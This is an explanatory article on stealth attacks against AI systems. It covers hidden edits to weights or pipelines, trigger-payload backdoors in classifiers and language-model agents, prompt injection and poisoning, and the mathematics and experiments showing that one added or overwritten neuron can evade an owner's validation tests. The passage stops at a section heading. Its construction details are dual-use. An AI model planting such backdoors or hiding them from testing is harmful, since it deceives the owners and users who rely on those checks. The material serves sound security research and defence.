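# Stealth attacks on AI systems: hidden changes to the model or its pipeline

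## Attacks on the input and attacks on the system

A stealth attack on an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a hidden change to the system itself. The changed system gives the same or nearly the same results on its owner's tests, but it produces an output chosen by the attacker when it receives a particular input or kind of input. The change may be in the numbers that make up a trained model, in the data or program that produced them, in the files and software around the model, or in the hardware that runs it. Tyukin, Higham and Gorban (2020) introduced the term in *On Adversarial Examples and Stealth Attacks in Artificial Intelligence Systems* and proved that, under certain assumptions, changing a single unit of a neural network can be enough for such an attack. Most earlier research on attacks against AI dealt with attackers who alter the inputs or the training data and leave the finished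 system alone.

### One road sign, two attacks

A car might use a camera and an image classifier, a program that assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of categories such as "stop" or "speed limit". If an attacker puts a few black and white stickers on a stop sign, a human driver still sees a stop sign, but the classifier labels it as a speed limit. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes an experiment by Eykholt and co-workers in which stickers on physical road signs caused a sign classifier to misidentify them. Such an attack doesn't change the classifier its makers shipped, and the error goes away when the stickers are removed.

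An attack on the system can leave the sign unchanged. For example, a programmer on the team that builds the classifier could pick an ordinary stop sign at one junction and change a few numbers inside the classifier so that it labels pictures of that sign "speed limit". The team's tests would give the same results as before, because none of the test pictures shows that sign. When a car using the classifier reached the junction, the classifier would mislabel the stop sign, though anyone who examined the sign would find nothing wrong with it.

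### What there is to change

A neural network is a long calculation built from simple units called neurons. Each neuron takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the products and subtracts a threshold. It then passes the result through an activation function. One common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero:

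output = max(0, w·x − b)

Here x is the list of inputs, w the list of weights, w·x the sum of the products and b the threshold. Suppose the weights are 2 and −1 and the threshold is 3. The inputs (1, 1) give 2 − 1 − 3 = −2, so the neuron outputs zero. The inputs (4, 1) give 8 − 1 − 3 = 4, so the neuron outputs 4. An attacker wants a neuron that outputs zero on almost all inputs and a large number on a chosen few, and the right weights can produce one.

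Training sets the weights, and a modern language model has billions of them. The developer saves them in a file called a checkpoint, and anyone who has this file can run, copy or alter the model. Partway through the calculation, the network represents its input, such as a photograph, as a list of numbers called a feature vector. The space of all such vectors is the latent space.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only under a certain condition. The trigger is the input, or feature of an input, that sets it off, and the payload is the output the attacker wants. At the junction, the sign is the trigger and "speed limit" is the payload. Payloads become more serious when the model is an agent, meaning a language model connected to tools so that its output can be a command that a computer carries out. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) studies backdoors in such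 agents. Some of the triggers it studies appear in the user's request, such as the name of a particular organization. Others appear in the middle of a task, such as the name of a server in the output of a program the agent has run.

An attacker could change an AI system at any stage, from collecting the training data to running the finished service. Developers first pre-train the model on data, which for language models comes largely from the public web, and then fine-tune it in shorter rounds on selected examples. Other people may compress the trained model by storing its weights less precisely (quantization), fine-tune it again, or merge it with another model. A company then builds the model into an application by adding standing instructions (the system prompt), documents for the model to draw on, and a program that carries out what the model outputs. Finally, compilers and chips turn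 all of this into a running service. Vassilev and colleagues note that, for generative models, different organizations often do these jobs.

### Four kinds of attack

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that an unmodified model gets it wrong. In Tyukin and colleagues' 2020 paper, an input y is a δ-adversarial example for x under a classifier F if F(y) ≠ F(x) and the distance between x and y is at most δ. An attacker with full access to the weights can calculate which small changes affect the output most. Attackers without that access can find adversarial examples by trial and error, and Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than a thousand queries.

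Prompt injection is an attack on applications built around language models. These applications combine the designer's trusted instructions with untrusted text, and the model receives both through the same channel. The attacker writes the untrusted text so that the model follows it instead of doing what the designer intended. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants the text in a web page, email or document that the model will later process for someone else.

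Data poisoning means planting examples in the training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. According to Vassilev and colleagues, the first poisoning attack to plant a backdoor was BadNets in 2017. Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some training images and relabeled them as a target category. The trained classifier then put any image with the patch into that category. The attacker never has to touch the weights, because the owner's own training run changes them.

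In direct modification, the attacker manually edits trained weights, adds or removes neurons, or alters the code, files or hardware used to train and run the model.

*The Feasibility and Inevitability of Stealth Attacks* (Tyukin, Higham and colleagues, 2021) reserves the term "stealth attack" for direct modification of the model and gives two reasons for separating it from data poisoning. A direct edit needs no retraining. It can also leave the model's outputs exactly the same on the validation set, the finite list of test inputs that the owner keeps secret, whereas a poisoning attack counts as successful if performance stays within a margin that the owner expects. These differences matter more to the attacker than to the owner, who in either case has a model that passes its tests and contains a backdoor, so it makes sense to call both stealth attacks.

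| Attack | What the attacker must access | When it happens | How long it lasts | What a defender could inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial example | The input, plus the weights, query access or a similar model to design it with | During use | As long as the altered input is in front of the model | The input |
| Prompt injection | Text that the model will process | During use | As long as the text stays in the conversation or the source document | The input, retrieved documents, logs |
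| Data poisoning | Part of the training data | Before or during training | Until someone removes the backdoor or replaces the model | The dataset, the weights, the model's behaviour |
| Direct modification | Write access to weights, code, files or hardware | Any stage from training to deployment | Until someone restores or replaces the altered part | The altered part, ideally beside a clean copy, and the model's behaviour |

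The last column matters most for defence. Zeng and colleagues point out that a defender who controls what goes into a model can try to find and filter out injected instructions. If the backdoor is in the weights, that defender has nothing to filter, because the trigger can be harmless text that contains no instruction.

The type of trigger also affects how much work the attacker has left to do. Vassilev and colleagues describe backdoor attacks as the only ones in the literature that need control of both the training data and the test data. This is true of BadNets, where someone has to put the patch on the image, but less so of an agent whose trigger is the name of a server, because that name will eventually come up in the agent's normal work without the attacker's help.

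### How NIST sorts them

The NIST taxonomy (AI 100-2) is the nearest thing the field has to a standard vocabulary. Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the type of system (predictive, like the sign classifier, or generative, like a chatbot), the stage at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. The four kinds of attack are distinguished mainly by the attacker's capabilities. An attacker who controls test inputs can carry out evasion, the taxonomy's name for attacks with adversarial examples. Query access allows direct prompt injection, while "resource control", the ability to alter documents or web pages that the model will take in, allows indirect prompt injection. Control of training data allows data poisoning, and control of the model's parameters allows "model poisoning". For predictive systems, the taxonomy lists control of the source code,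 including third-party libraries, as a separate capability.

The glossary has no entry for "stealth attack". The closest is "trojan", a hard-to-detect malicious modification to a model that changes what the model does when the attacker gives a signal. According to the entry, this trigger must be rare in normal operation, or users will become suspicious.

An edit to finished weights does not fit neatly into the taxonomy. The glossary limits poisoning to the training stage, but the section on model poisoning includes attempts to "directly modify the trained ML model". The attack that Tyukin, Higham and Gorban describe therefore counts as model poisoning only under the section's description. Vassilev and colleagues also leave attacks on the platforms that run AI systems to ordinary cybersecurity, so a tampered chip would probably fall outside the taxonomy even if its only purpose were to make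 a model misbehave.

This edition dates from March 2025 and is the current final version. On 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor that focuses on attacks against agents and is open for comment until 18 December.

### Hard cases

Suppose an employee adds a line to an application's system prompt so that the model recommends a certain supplier whenever a customer mentions a certain product. The weights are unchanged. This is better described as a modification of the pipeline than as prompt injection, which under NIST's definition requires untrusted input joined to a prompt from a more trusted party. Here the attacker has rewritten the trusted part, and none of the classes in NIST's taxonomy quite fits. If the owner's tests never mention the product, the modification is also a stealth attack. A customer who types text meant to override the same system prompt is attempting an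 ordinary prompt injection. The employee's change is easy for a defender to find because a system prompt is readable text, and comparing it with the approved version would expose the extra line.

A poisoned retrieval database is harder to classify. Many applications use retrieval-augmented generation, which means they search a store of documents and give the relevant ones to the model along with the user's question. Vassilev and colleagues cite an attack called Phantom that can pursue a range of aims with only one planted document. They call this "knowledge base poisoning" but classify it as indirect prompt injection, because the attacker controls a resource and not the model. That seems right for a system that searches the open web, where anyone can publish. It is less convincing for a company's internal database, which the owner may test once and then treat as a fixed part of the product.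 A document planted there can have no effect for months, until somebody asks the right question, and can leave the test results unchanged. It behaves like a stealth attack in this respect, even though a person could open the document and read the evidence.

Some triggers also fool a clean model, so finding a trigger does not prove that somebody planted a backdoor. For example, a tester might find a patch that makes a downloaded classifier label nearly every picture "speed limit", even though nobody tampered with the classifier. Moosavi-Dezfooli and co-workers, whose result the NIST taxonomy includes, built small "universal" perturbations that make an untampered classifier misjudge most images, and the same perturbation often works on networks with a different design. Similarly, some strings of text make untampered language models comply with many different requests, and these strings carry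 over from one model to another.

Testing the patch on a clean copy of the model would show whether it is evidence of tampering. If the patch fools the clean copy in the same way, it is an adversarial example and not evidence of tampering. The formal definition in Tyukin and colleagues' 2021 paper includes this comparison, because it requires the original and altered systems to respond differently to the trigger, regardless of which answer is correct. But defenders often have no clean copy, and without one they may be unable to tell whether the model was altered. Vassilev and colleagues report that Khaddaj and co-workers showed that backdoors are indistinguishable from features that occur naturally in the data unless one makes further assumptions about the attack.

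Sometimes no clean copy of the model ever existed, because the developer put the hidden behaviour in on purpose. Vassilev and colleagues classify maliciously designed models as supply-chain model poisoning. This fits when the developer hands the model to someone else, because the buyer then owns and tests the model and is the target of the attack. But a developer may instead run the model and conceal the behaviour only from the public. The owner is then the attacker and has not been deceived, so "stealth attack" is strictly the wrong term. The backdoor still exists, though, and the model's users are no better off. They have no earlier file to compare the model with, so they would have to judge it against what the developer told them about it.

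### Who could do it

The attacker in the 2020 paper is an insider, a "mischievous, disgruntled, malevolent or corrupt" member of a large software team. Tyukin and colleagues added in 2021 that the attacker could also be someone in an IT role where the system runs. Insiders have the widest choice of methods. They may be able to edit the weights, architecture or code, and a developer of the model may also have access to the training data.

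Some clients have an outside company train their model, typically because they lack the computing power. That company can control the data, the training code and even the random numbers used in training, while the client may see only the finished model. Vassilev and colleagues describe an attack that manipulates only the random numbers and lowers the model's performance on chosen categories. They say that defending against a supplier with this much control "remains challenging".

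Redistributors take a published checkpoint, alter it and publish it again. An attacker can easily become one. According to Zeng and colleagues, self-hosted agents often run a quantized, fine-tuned or merged checkpoint from a public hub instead of the original release, so an unfamiliar uploader and a changed file need not look odd. The redistributor has full control of the weights but no control over what happens after publication. In Zeng and colleagues' scenario, the attacker cannot touch the victim's system prompt, the program around the model or the machine it runs on, so the checkpoint must contain everything the attack needs.

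An intruder breaks into the place where an organization stores or builds its models, which is an ordinary cybersecurity problem. The intruder may then have the same write access as an insider, but presumably for less time and with less knowledge of the system, which would favour a small edit over anything that requires a training run. Someone who publishes web pages in the hope that a developer will collect them as training data needs no access to the organization, but can only poison the training data.

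Any of these people might know the owner's tests, but a careful owner will try to keep them secret. Tyukin and colleagues observed in 2020 that an attacker who has the validation set and can change a large part of the model can easily retrain it to give the old answers on the tests and the new one on the trigger. They studied the harder case of an attacker who has never seen the tests and can change only one element of the network.

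## How one neuron can hide a stealth attack

In 2020, Tyukin and colleagues proved that an attacker who changes only one neuron is almost certain to pass the owner's tests without ever having seen them. This holds if the model's latent space has enough dimensions and the attacker can place the trigger anywhere in it. Their short proof shows how to construct the neuron.

### The ε-Δ definition

Let F(u) be the original system's output on an input u, and G(u) the output after the attack. For a classifier, take the output to be the score for one category, such as "speed limit". The owner has a secret validation set V of at most M inputs, records the original output on each, and later checks the running system against that record. In the version of the definition that Tyukin and colleagues published in 2021, an ε-Δ stealth attack succeeds if there is a trigger u′, known to the attacker and unknown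 to the owner, such that

|F(u) − G(u)| ≤ ε for every u in V, and

|F(u′) − G(u′)| ≥ Δ.

The first condition lets the attack pass the tests. If the owner's check ignores differences below 0.001, an attack with ε = 0.0001 will get through. With ε = 0, the outputs on V are identical, so comparing them cannot reveal the change. The condition covers only V, so an edit that ruined the model's answers on millions of ordinary inputs outside V would still satisfy it.

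The second condition requires the trigger to change the output by exactly Δ in the 2020 version and by at least Δ in the later one. Δ has to be large enough to change the decision. If "stop" leads "speed limit" by 12 points on the trigger, the attacker has to raise the "speed limit" score by more than 12 to change the answer. The attacker decides which category wins by choosing which score to raise.

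The trigger u′ has to stay secret, just as V does. An owner who knew u′ could add it to V, and then no attack could meet both conditions for any ε smaller than Δ.

The early versions of the definition also assume that the attacker knows M, the upper limit on the number of tests. Tyukin and colleagues dropped this assumption in their 2024 journal version. The attacker can construct the attack without knowing M, and needs it only to estimate how likely the attack is to work.

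### Building the neuron

The attacker leaves the early layers of the network alone and works with the feature vectors they produce. Suppose that we have rescaled these vectors so that those of all the test inputs lie in a ball of radius 1 around the origin. Call the trigger's feature vector t. The attacker adds one neuron, whose output goes straight into the score:

G(u) = F(u) + max(0, w·x − b), where x is the feature vector of u.

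The neuron's weights point in the direction of the trigger t and are given by w = κt, where κ is the gain. Its threshold is b = κ(1 + γ)‖t‖²/2, where ‖t‖ is the length of t and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how close to the trigger an input must be for the neuron to respond.

The inner product t·x measures how far x extends in the direction of t. For two vectors of length 1, it is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. All points with the same value of t·x lie on a plane perpendicular to t, and the threshold puts one such plane just short of the trigger. The neuron outputs zero except beyond this plane, where only a small cap of the ball lies, with the trigger in it.

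With a trigger of norm ‖t‖ = 1, γ = 0.9 and Δ = 50, a gain of κ = 2Δ/((1 − γ)‖t‖²) = 100/0.1 = 1,000 produces exactly Δ on the trigger. The threshold is then 1,000 × 0.95 = 950.

| Inner product with the trigger | Weighted sum minus threshold | Neuron's output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −950 | 0 |
| 0.90 | −50 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.97 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 (the trigger) | 50 | 50 |

The attack passes the tests if every test point has an inner product of 0.9 or less with the trigger. The neuron then outputs zero on all of V, so ε = 0. The range from 0.9 to 0.95 is a safety margin. The neuron also responds, but more weakly, to inputs whose feature vectors are very close to the trigger's, so a slightly different picture of the same subject may still work.

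With a sigmoid, an activation function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1, the output is never exactly zero, so the attacker has to accept a small positive ε. In the same example, keeping the change to at most 0.01 on the tests and at least 50 on the trigger would take a gain of about 170, and the neuron's output would then be multiplied by about 50. The safety margin is needed here because the sigmoid has to rise from almost 0 to almost 1 within it.

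The attacker can add the neuron to the model, which is the case the theorems cover, or overwrite an existing neuron to keep the architecture unchanged. Overwriting removes the old neuron's contribution, so the attacker looks for a dormant neuron, one whose removal barely changes the model's outputs on ordinary inputs. Tyukin and colleagues chose the neuron with the smallest outgoing weights in its layer and connected its replacement only to the category they wanted.

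### Why the cap misses the tests

This would be a poor plan in two or three dimensions. The directions whose inner product with a given direction exceeds 0.9 form a cap that covers 14% of a circle or 5% of an ordinary sphere, so some of 1,000 scattered test points would almost certainly fall in it. In 20 dimensions, the cap's share is about 1.4 in 100 million.

A vector of length 1 divides its length among all its coordinates, so the inner product of two random directions in n dimensions is typically about 1/√n. In 100 dimensions that is 0.1, and a value of 0.9 is nine standard deviations from zero. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are therefore nearly perpendicular, and the space can hold a great many of them. According to *General stochastic separation theorems with optimal bounds* (Grechuk, Gorban and Tyukin, 2020), N random directions are very likely to be almost perpendicular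 to each other once the dimension exceeds a constant times the logarithm of N.

The reasoning so far assumes that the test points are random, which an attacker can't count on. The 2020 theorem avoids this assumption by making the trigger random instead. It relies on a geometric argument from *Correction of AI systems by linear discriminants* (Gorban, Golubkov and colleagues, 2018).

Consider one test point, with feature vector y. It spoils the attack if it reaches too far in the trigger's direction, that is, if t·y ≥ γ‖t‖². Dividing by γ and completing the square turns this into

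‖t − y/(2γ)‖ ≤ ‖y‖/(2γ).

This is the equation of a ball. For a given test point, the triggers that it would spoil all lie in a ball centred at y/(2γ), and the radius is at most 1/(2γ) because y has length at most 1. The volume of an n-dimensional ball is proportional to the nth power of its radius, so this excluded ball has at most (1/(2γ))ⁿ times the volume of the unit ball. M test points exclude at most M times as much. If the attacker draws t uniformly at random from the unit ball, then

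probability of success ≥ 1 − M(1/(2γ))ⁿ.

With γ = 0.9, each excluded ball has a radius of about 0.56. In the plane, it can cover 31% of the unit disc. In 20 dimensions, it covers less than a thousandth of 1% of the unit ball, so 1,000 tests exclude at most 0.8% of the possible triggers and the attack succeeds with a probability of more than 99%. In nine dimensions, the lower bound on that probability for 1,000 tests is 1 − 5.04 = −4.04, which is uninformative because probabilities are never negative. The bound first becomes positive in 12 dimensions, where it guarantees a success rate of about 14%.

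The argument assumes the best case for the owner, in which the excluded balls never overlap and each lies wholly inside the unit ball. It holds for any arrangement of the test points, so the owner could not defeat it by spacing them cleverly. The only randomness is in the attacker's choice of trigger. The attacker can supply this randomness, provided some real input has the feature vector drawn.

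The draw need not be perfectly uniform either. Grechuk and colleagues repeated the proof for triggers drawn from a distribution that favours some regions, as long as its density is at most a certain multiple of the uniform density. That multiple may grow exponentially with n, but allowing less uniform draws means more dimensions are needed. In an example with γ = 0.8, they allowed the density in 100 dimensions to reach about 3 trillion times the uniform level, and a random point was still separable from any 828,180 others with 99% probability. In 50 dimensions, with a correspondingly smaller multiple, the limit was 91 points.

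This mathematics came from work on repairing AI systems. Gorban and colleagues wanted to correct a known error without retraining the system or harming what it already did well. Their "corrector" has a simple classifier that recognizes the situation where the error occurs and a rule that substitutes a different answer. They had tried it on systems that detect pedestrians in video. The attack neuron is also a corrector, except that the answer it replaces may have been right. The same property of high-dimensional space lets an owner fix one mistake, or an attacker insert one, with little effort and without disturbing the rest of the system's behavior.

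### How many tests would be enough

If the chance that M tests expose the neuron is at most M(1/(2γ))ⁿ, an owner needs at least 0.01 × (2γ)ⁿ tests for even a 1% chance of exposing it. For γ = 0.9, that is about 1,300 tests in 20 dimensions, 58 billion in 50 dimensions and 3 × 10²³ in 100 dimensions. As γ approaches 1, this minimum approaches 0.01 × 2ⁿ.

These figures are minimums, because a validation set of that size removes the attacker's guarantee but may still miss the attack. In 20 dimensions, for example, 200,000 tests would push the bound below zero, yet the attack might still succeed nearly every time.

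The n in these formulas should be read as the data's intrinsic dimension, a measure of how easily the feature vectors can be separated from one another, rather than simply the length of each vector. Grechuk and colleagues give the example of data that lie along a straight line, which are one-dimensional even if each point has thousands of attributes. Gorban and colleagues estimate intrinsic dimension by measuring how often one randomly chosen data point fails to separate from another, then finding the dimension in which evenly spread points would fail equally often. *Stealth edits to large language models*, a 2024 paper, uses a related measure for text and proves that the chance of an ordinary prompt setting off the attack falls exponentially as the intrinsic dimension rises. A layer with 1,000 neurons may have an intrinsic dimension far below 1,000, in which case the 2020 theorem gives the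 attacker a much weaker guarantee than the layer's size suggests.

### From feature vectors to real inputs

The 2020 theorem has the attacker draw a feature vector at random, but it doesn't cover how to find an input that produces that vector. If the input comes from a camera, there may be no picture that produces it exactly. To deal with this, the 2021 paper splits the system into a part that turns an input into a feature vector and a part that turns the feature vector into a decision. The attacker draws a random target vector of length δ, on a scale where the ball that holds the test points has radius 1, and then searches for an input whose feature vector is close to the target. The error of the search is at most αδ, so α = 0 means an exact match and α = 0.1 means a miss of up to a tenth of the target's length.

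The attacker also needs a radius R for the ball before rescaling. An overestimate is enough, and Tyukin and colleagues estimated R in their experiments from a small sample of data. A trigger outside the ball always works, because a plane can separate it from the whole ball. An attacker who wants the trigger's feature vector to be no longer than those of ordinary inputs must choose a trigger inside the ball.

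Their first theorem bounds the probability of success from below by 1 − Mp. Here p is the share of a sphere's surface taken up by a cap, and the angle from the centre of the cap to its edge is

arccos(γ(1 − α)δ) + arcsin(α).

The first term is the angle within which a test point could set off the neuron. The second allows for the search error, which can tilt the trigger away from the random direction by at most arcsin(α). A short trigger (small δ) or an inaccurate search (large α) makes the cap wider and the guarantee weaker.

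The 2020 bound could never exceed 1 − M/2ⁿ, whatever γ the attacker chose, because a trigger drawn from the whole ball may land near the middle, where test points further out can activate the neuron more strongly than the trigger does. This theorem removes that limit when the trigger lies on the outer surface (δ = 1). If the search is perfect, the attacker can shrink the cap as far as necessary by moving γ towards 1, and the probability of success approaches 1 in any fixed dimension.

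In nine dimensions, where the earlier bound was useless, the new theorem guarantees a success probability of about 80% for γ = 0.9, 98.7% for γ = 0.95 and over 99.99% for γ = 0.99, with 1,000 tests, δ = 1 and α = 0. Raising γ requires larger weights. At γ = 0.99, the gain in the worked example rises from 1,000 to 10,000 and the threshold from 950 to 9,950, so the neuron's output climbs from zero to 50 over a tenth of the previous distance. With δ = 1, the attacker also has to hit the target exactly, because the theorem requires (1 + α)δ ≤ 1.

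### Triggers that resemble a chosen input

A trigger from a random point in latent space might look like noise. The second theorem lets the attacker start from a chosen input, such as a photograph of a particular stop sign, and look for a trigger near it. The proof moves the origin of the latent space to the chosen input's feature vector, then applies the first theorem unchanged. The threshold shifts accordingly, and the radius R now has to cover the distances from the test points to the chosen input. The same values of γ, δ and α give the same guarantee.

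The attacker has to compromise on δ, which is now the distance between the trigger and the chosen input, relative to R. A small δ keeps the trigger's feature vector close to the original's, but it also widens the cap, which makes the cap more likely to contain a test point. An attacker with several suitable inputs can run the search on each and keep the one that gives the smallest α.

The theorem does not quite cover an attacker who wants to use an existing, unaltered stop sign as the trigger. That sign's feature vector is not random, and it may well lie close to those of other stop signs in the validation set. The theorem's trigger is an altered version of the chosen picture, which someone would have to put in front of the camera. The same neuron might still work with the unaltered sign, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

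### Concentrational collapse

The first two theorems hold for every validation set, even one designed to be as hard as possible for the attacker. They therefore understate the attacker's chances against ordinary validation sets, which owners usually collect by sampling. The third theorem assumes that the test inputs are random. Their feature vectors, and that of the chosen input, must lie in a ball of radius R/2. A constant C limits how much probability any small region of the ball can hold, and C = 1 corresponds to an even spread.

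The difference comes from how the proofs count failures. In the first two theorems, each of the M tests adds its own chance that the random trigger points the wrong way, so the total grows in proportion to M. The third proof first considers the risk that the trigger points towards the centre of the cloud of data. This risk is small because, in high dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the direction of the centre, and it counts only once, however many tests there are. If the trigger points away from the centre, each random test point has only a tiny chance of landing in the cap, and M multiplies this much smaller number.

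Tyukin and colleagues compared the two guarantees for n = 200, M = 2,500, γ = 0.9, δ = 1/3 and C = 100:

| Search error α | Guaranteed probability of success, any validation set | Guaranteed probability of success, random validation set |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | Theorem does not apply | 0.0004 |
| 0.25 | Theorem does not apply | 0.014 |
| 0.20 | −703.2 | 0.148 |
| 0.15 | −161.9 | 0.533 |
| 0.10 | −17.0 | 0.886 |
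| 0.05 | 0.105 | 0.990 |
| 0.01 | 0.956 | 0.999 |

At α = 0.1, the first guarantee is worthless and the second is 89%. The first is so sensitive to accuracy because the cap is already wide. With δ = 1/3 and a perfect search, the cap's edge is about 73 degrees from its centre, and an error of 0.1 widens that to 80 degrees. In 200 dimensions, most directions are within a few degrees of perpendicular to the centre, so a small widening takes in many more of them.

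Tyukin and colleagues call this effect "concentrational collapse". A validation set that looks large enough under the first two theorems is small under the third. An owner who saw −17.0 and concluded that 2,500 tests were enough would have misread the formula, because a negative lower bound doesn't rule out any probability. In the paper's experiments, some attacks succeeded even when the first bound was negative.

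The third theorem also covers an attacker who can move the trigger in only a few directions. This matters because in many networks most of the numbers in a feature vector are zero for any given input, and an attacker who wants an inconspicuous trigger may have to leave them at zero. With only five directions available and the other values as in the table, the guaranteed probability of success ranges from 33% at α = 0.3 to 67% at α = 0.01. The older type of bound, applied to those five dimensions, is below −700 wherever it applies, so it guarantees nothing.

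The stronger result, the third theorem, assumes that the test data are random and well spread. If an owner deliberately added unusual inputs to the validation set, the third theorem would no longer apply, but the first two still would.

### The same geometry in adversarial examples

The 2020 paper also contains a theorem about adversarial examples, and dimension drives that one as well. Consider a category A whose feature vectors lie mostly in a ball of radius r. Suppose that from any point on the surface of this ball, a step of length d is enough to reach a point that the classifier puts in another category. Suppose also that the data are not too concentrated inside the ball. Tyukin and colleagues proved that a random data point then has an adversarial example within a distance of s + d with a probability of at least

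P(A) × (ν − C(1 − s/r)ⁿ).

P(A) is the share of all data that belongs to category A, and ν is the share of that category that lies inside the ball and is correctly labelled as A. C again limits the bunching, and s is any distance smaller than r.

This proof also compares volumes. Any point in the ball that lies outside the inner ball of radius r − s is within s of the surface, and so within s + d of a wrong answer. The inner ball has only (1 − s/r)ⁿ of the volume. If s is 5% of r and the data are spread evenly through the ball, the inner ball contains 36% of the points in 20 dimensions but only 0.6% in 100 dimensions. In 100 dimensions, therefore, almost every input in category A is close to the edge of its category.

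Both theorems therefore rest on the fact that shrinking a ball slightly in high dimensions removes almost all of its volume. For adversarial examples, this puts most of the data near the edge of the category, where small changes to the input can alter the answer. For stealth attacks, it shrinks the set of triggers that the owner's tests could expose.

The theorems differ in what would protect the owner. The theorem on adversarial examples depends on how the data are spread, and it does not guarantee that such examples exist if the data cluster tightly enough near the middle of their category. Tyukin and colleagues therefore list concentrated data and fewer dimensions as two possible ways to make a system robust. Concentrated data do not help against the 2020 stealth attack, because its proof holds for any set of test points, however tightly clustered. Fewer dimensions weaken the guarantee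 that the attack succeeds, but under the 2021 theorem an attacker who can place the trigger precisely and use large weights can compensate.

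## Tests on image classifiers and the assumptions behind the theorems

The 2020 paper contained only proofs. In 2021, Tyukin and colleagues published the first experiments, on small image classifiers. For each attack they chose a target picture, searched for a trigger that resembled it and built a neuron from the trigger's feature vector. They counted the attack as a success if this neuron output exactly zero on every picture in the validation set, and as a failure otherwise, even if no picture changed category.

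### CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of 60,000 colour pictures, each 32 pixels square, in ten categories. Tyukin and colleagues trained one ResNet, a common design for image classifiers, on it. The network labelled 87.56% of the test pictures correctly. Their validation set was 1,000 random pictures from the training data. They took the targets from the test data and dimmed them to 70% of their brightness to make the attacker's job harder. In the theorems' notation, γ was 0.9, δ was 0.5 and Δ was 50.

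Of 20 attacks with an added neuron, 13 left all 1,000 validation pictures unaffected. In the other seven, some pictures activated the neuron. The successful triggers look very similar to their targets, although their feature vectors are quite different. Twenty attempts on one network is a small sample, and the result is consistent with a true success rate anywhere between about 40% and 85%.

The feature vectors had 128 entries, but on average only about nine were nonzero. This made it harder to find a trigger, because the search uses gradients to adjust the pixels and bring the feature vector closer to the one the attacker wants, and an entry that a ReLU holds at zero has zero gradient. The attack therefore used only the entries that were active for the target.

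The theorems guarantee nothing with so few dimensions. The 2020 lower bound on the probability of success is negative here, and the 2021 bound is even lower for a trigger this close to its target, about −95 with a perfect search. Nearly two-thirds of the attacks still worked. The bounds allow for the worst case, and attacks are easier with real pictures because the pictures cluster and many of them rule out the same triggers.

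### MNIST

The second set of experiments used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Tyukin and colleagues attacked 20 separately trained networks and validated each on 2,475 test pictures. The layer they attacked had 200 features, of which 109 to 128 were active for each target. They repeated the attacks in a reduced feature space, which kept only the 30 to 39 directions in which adding noise to the picture made the target's features vary most.

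| Experiment | Dimensions available to the attacker | δ | Successes, neuron added | Successes, neuron replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | About 9 | 1/2 | 13 of 20 | No count given |
| MNIST | 109–128 | 1/3 | 20 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| MNIST, reduced space | 32–39 | 1/3 | 10 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| MNIST, reduced space | 30–39 | 2/3 | 20 of 20 | 17 of 20 |

In the full feature space, the search missed the wanted feature vector by 18% to 44% of the distance between target and trigger. In 17 of the 20 cases, this error was too large for the 2021 theorem to apply. Even in the most accurate case, the theorem's bound is negative for any validation set of more than ten pictures. All 20 attacks with an added neuron still succeeded.

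Reducing the feature space halved the success rate. The search was much more accurate in the smaller space, with no error above 12%, so the loss of dimensions must have caused the drop. Success returned to its previous level when the attacker doubled δ, which puts the trigger twice as far from its target in feature space. The bound also rises with δ, from about −92 at δ = 1/3 to about 0.86 at δ = 2/3 for 35 dimensions and a perfect search. An owner who narrows the feature space therefore gains little against an attacker who accepts a less faithful trigger.

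The MNIST triggers are visibly altered but still recognizable as their targets. Tyukin and colleagues suggest that changes are harder to see when spread over three colour channels, as in CIFAR-10. They also tested the MNIST triggers on the networks from before the attack. In many cases the network gave the trigger the same label as its target, so those triggers were not just adversarial examples that would have worked without tampering.

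### Why a neuron can be replaced

Overwriting a neuron, instead of adding one, works only if the network can do without the old one.

When Tyukin and colleagues removed the 128 neurons of the tested CIFAR-10 layer one at a time, 85 of the removals changed no validation result. Each of the others changed fewer than 3% of the results, and mostly fewer than 1%. An attacker who has never seen the validation set can't run this test, and has to use the size of a neuron's outgoing weights to guess whether removing it would change the results.

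To test that guess, they trained 100 MNIST networks at each of five layer widths, from 10 to 400 neurons. Removing the neurons with the smallest outgoing weights left every validation result unchanged in more than 90% of cases at a width of 400, and in more than 60% at a width of 10. If the owner overlooked changes in up to 0.3% of results, the removal could go unnoticed in every network with a width of 100 or 400. Removal damaged the narrow networks more often and more severely.

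Layers of this size are tiny by current standards. The last feed-forward layer of the language model Nemotron-Terminal-8B has more than 12,000 neurons. Zeng and colleagues found in 2026 that they could silence 128 neurons at once in that layer, or in the last feed-forward layer of the larger Qwen3.6-27B, with almost no average change in the model's predictions on ordinary inputs.

### Larger classifiers

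Other researchers have edited the weights of image classifiers by different methods. In *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), manual edits to pre-trained models gave attack success rates of at least 96% and reduced accuracy by less than 3%. The attacker needed 50 to 250 sample inputs. Cao, Jia and colleagues needed no samples for the attack in *Data Free Backdoor Attacks*. They changed one neuron in each layer before the output layer, then adjusted the output layer to match. Their attack success rate was 100%, also with an accuracy loss below 3%. These attacks would fail the ε-Δ test with ε = 0 if they changed any output on the validation set. But their trigger is a patch that works on any picture, which is far more useful to an attacker than a single altered image.

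Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Staining and locking computer vision models without retraining*, use the stealth-attack neuron legitimately, as a watermark they call a "stain". An owner who suspects that a model has been stolen can show it the secret trigger and look for the response. In several layers of ResNet50 and VGG16, two widely used classifiers, and of two object detectors, they overwrote the neuron that had the smallest weights. They did the same in a vision transformer, a newer kind of network. In the main experiments, with 40 or 50 random neurons per layer, no ordinary picture activated a neuron more strongly than its trigger did. This is a weaker standard than requiring no response to ordinary pictures at all, but people actually use these networks.

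### Write access

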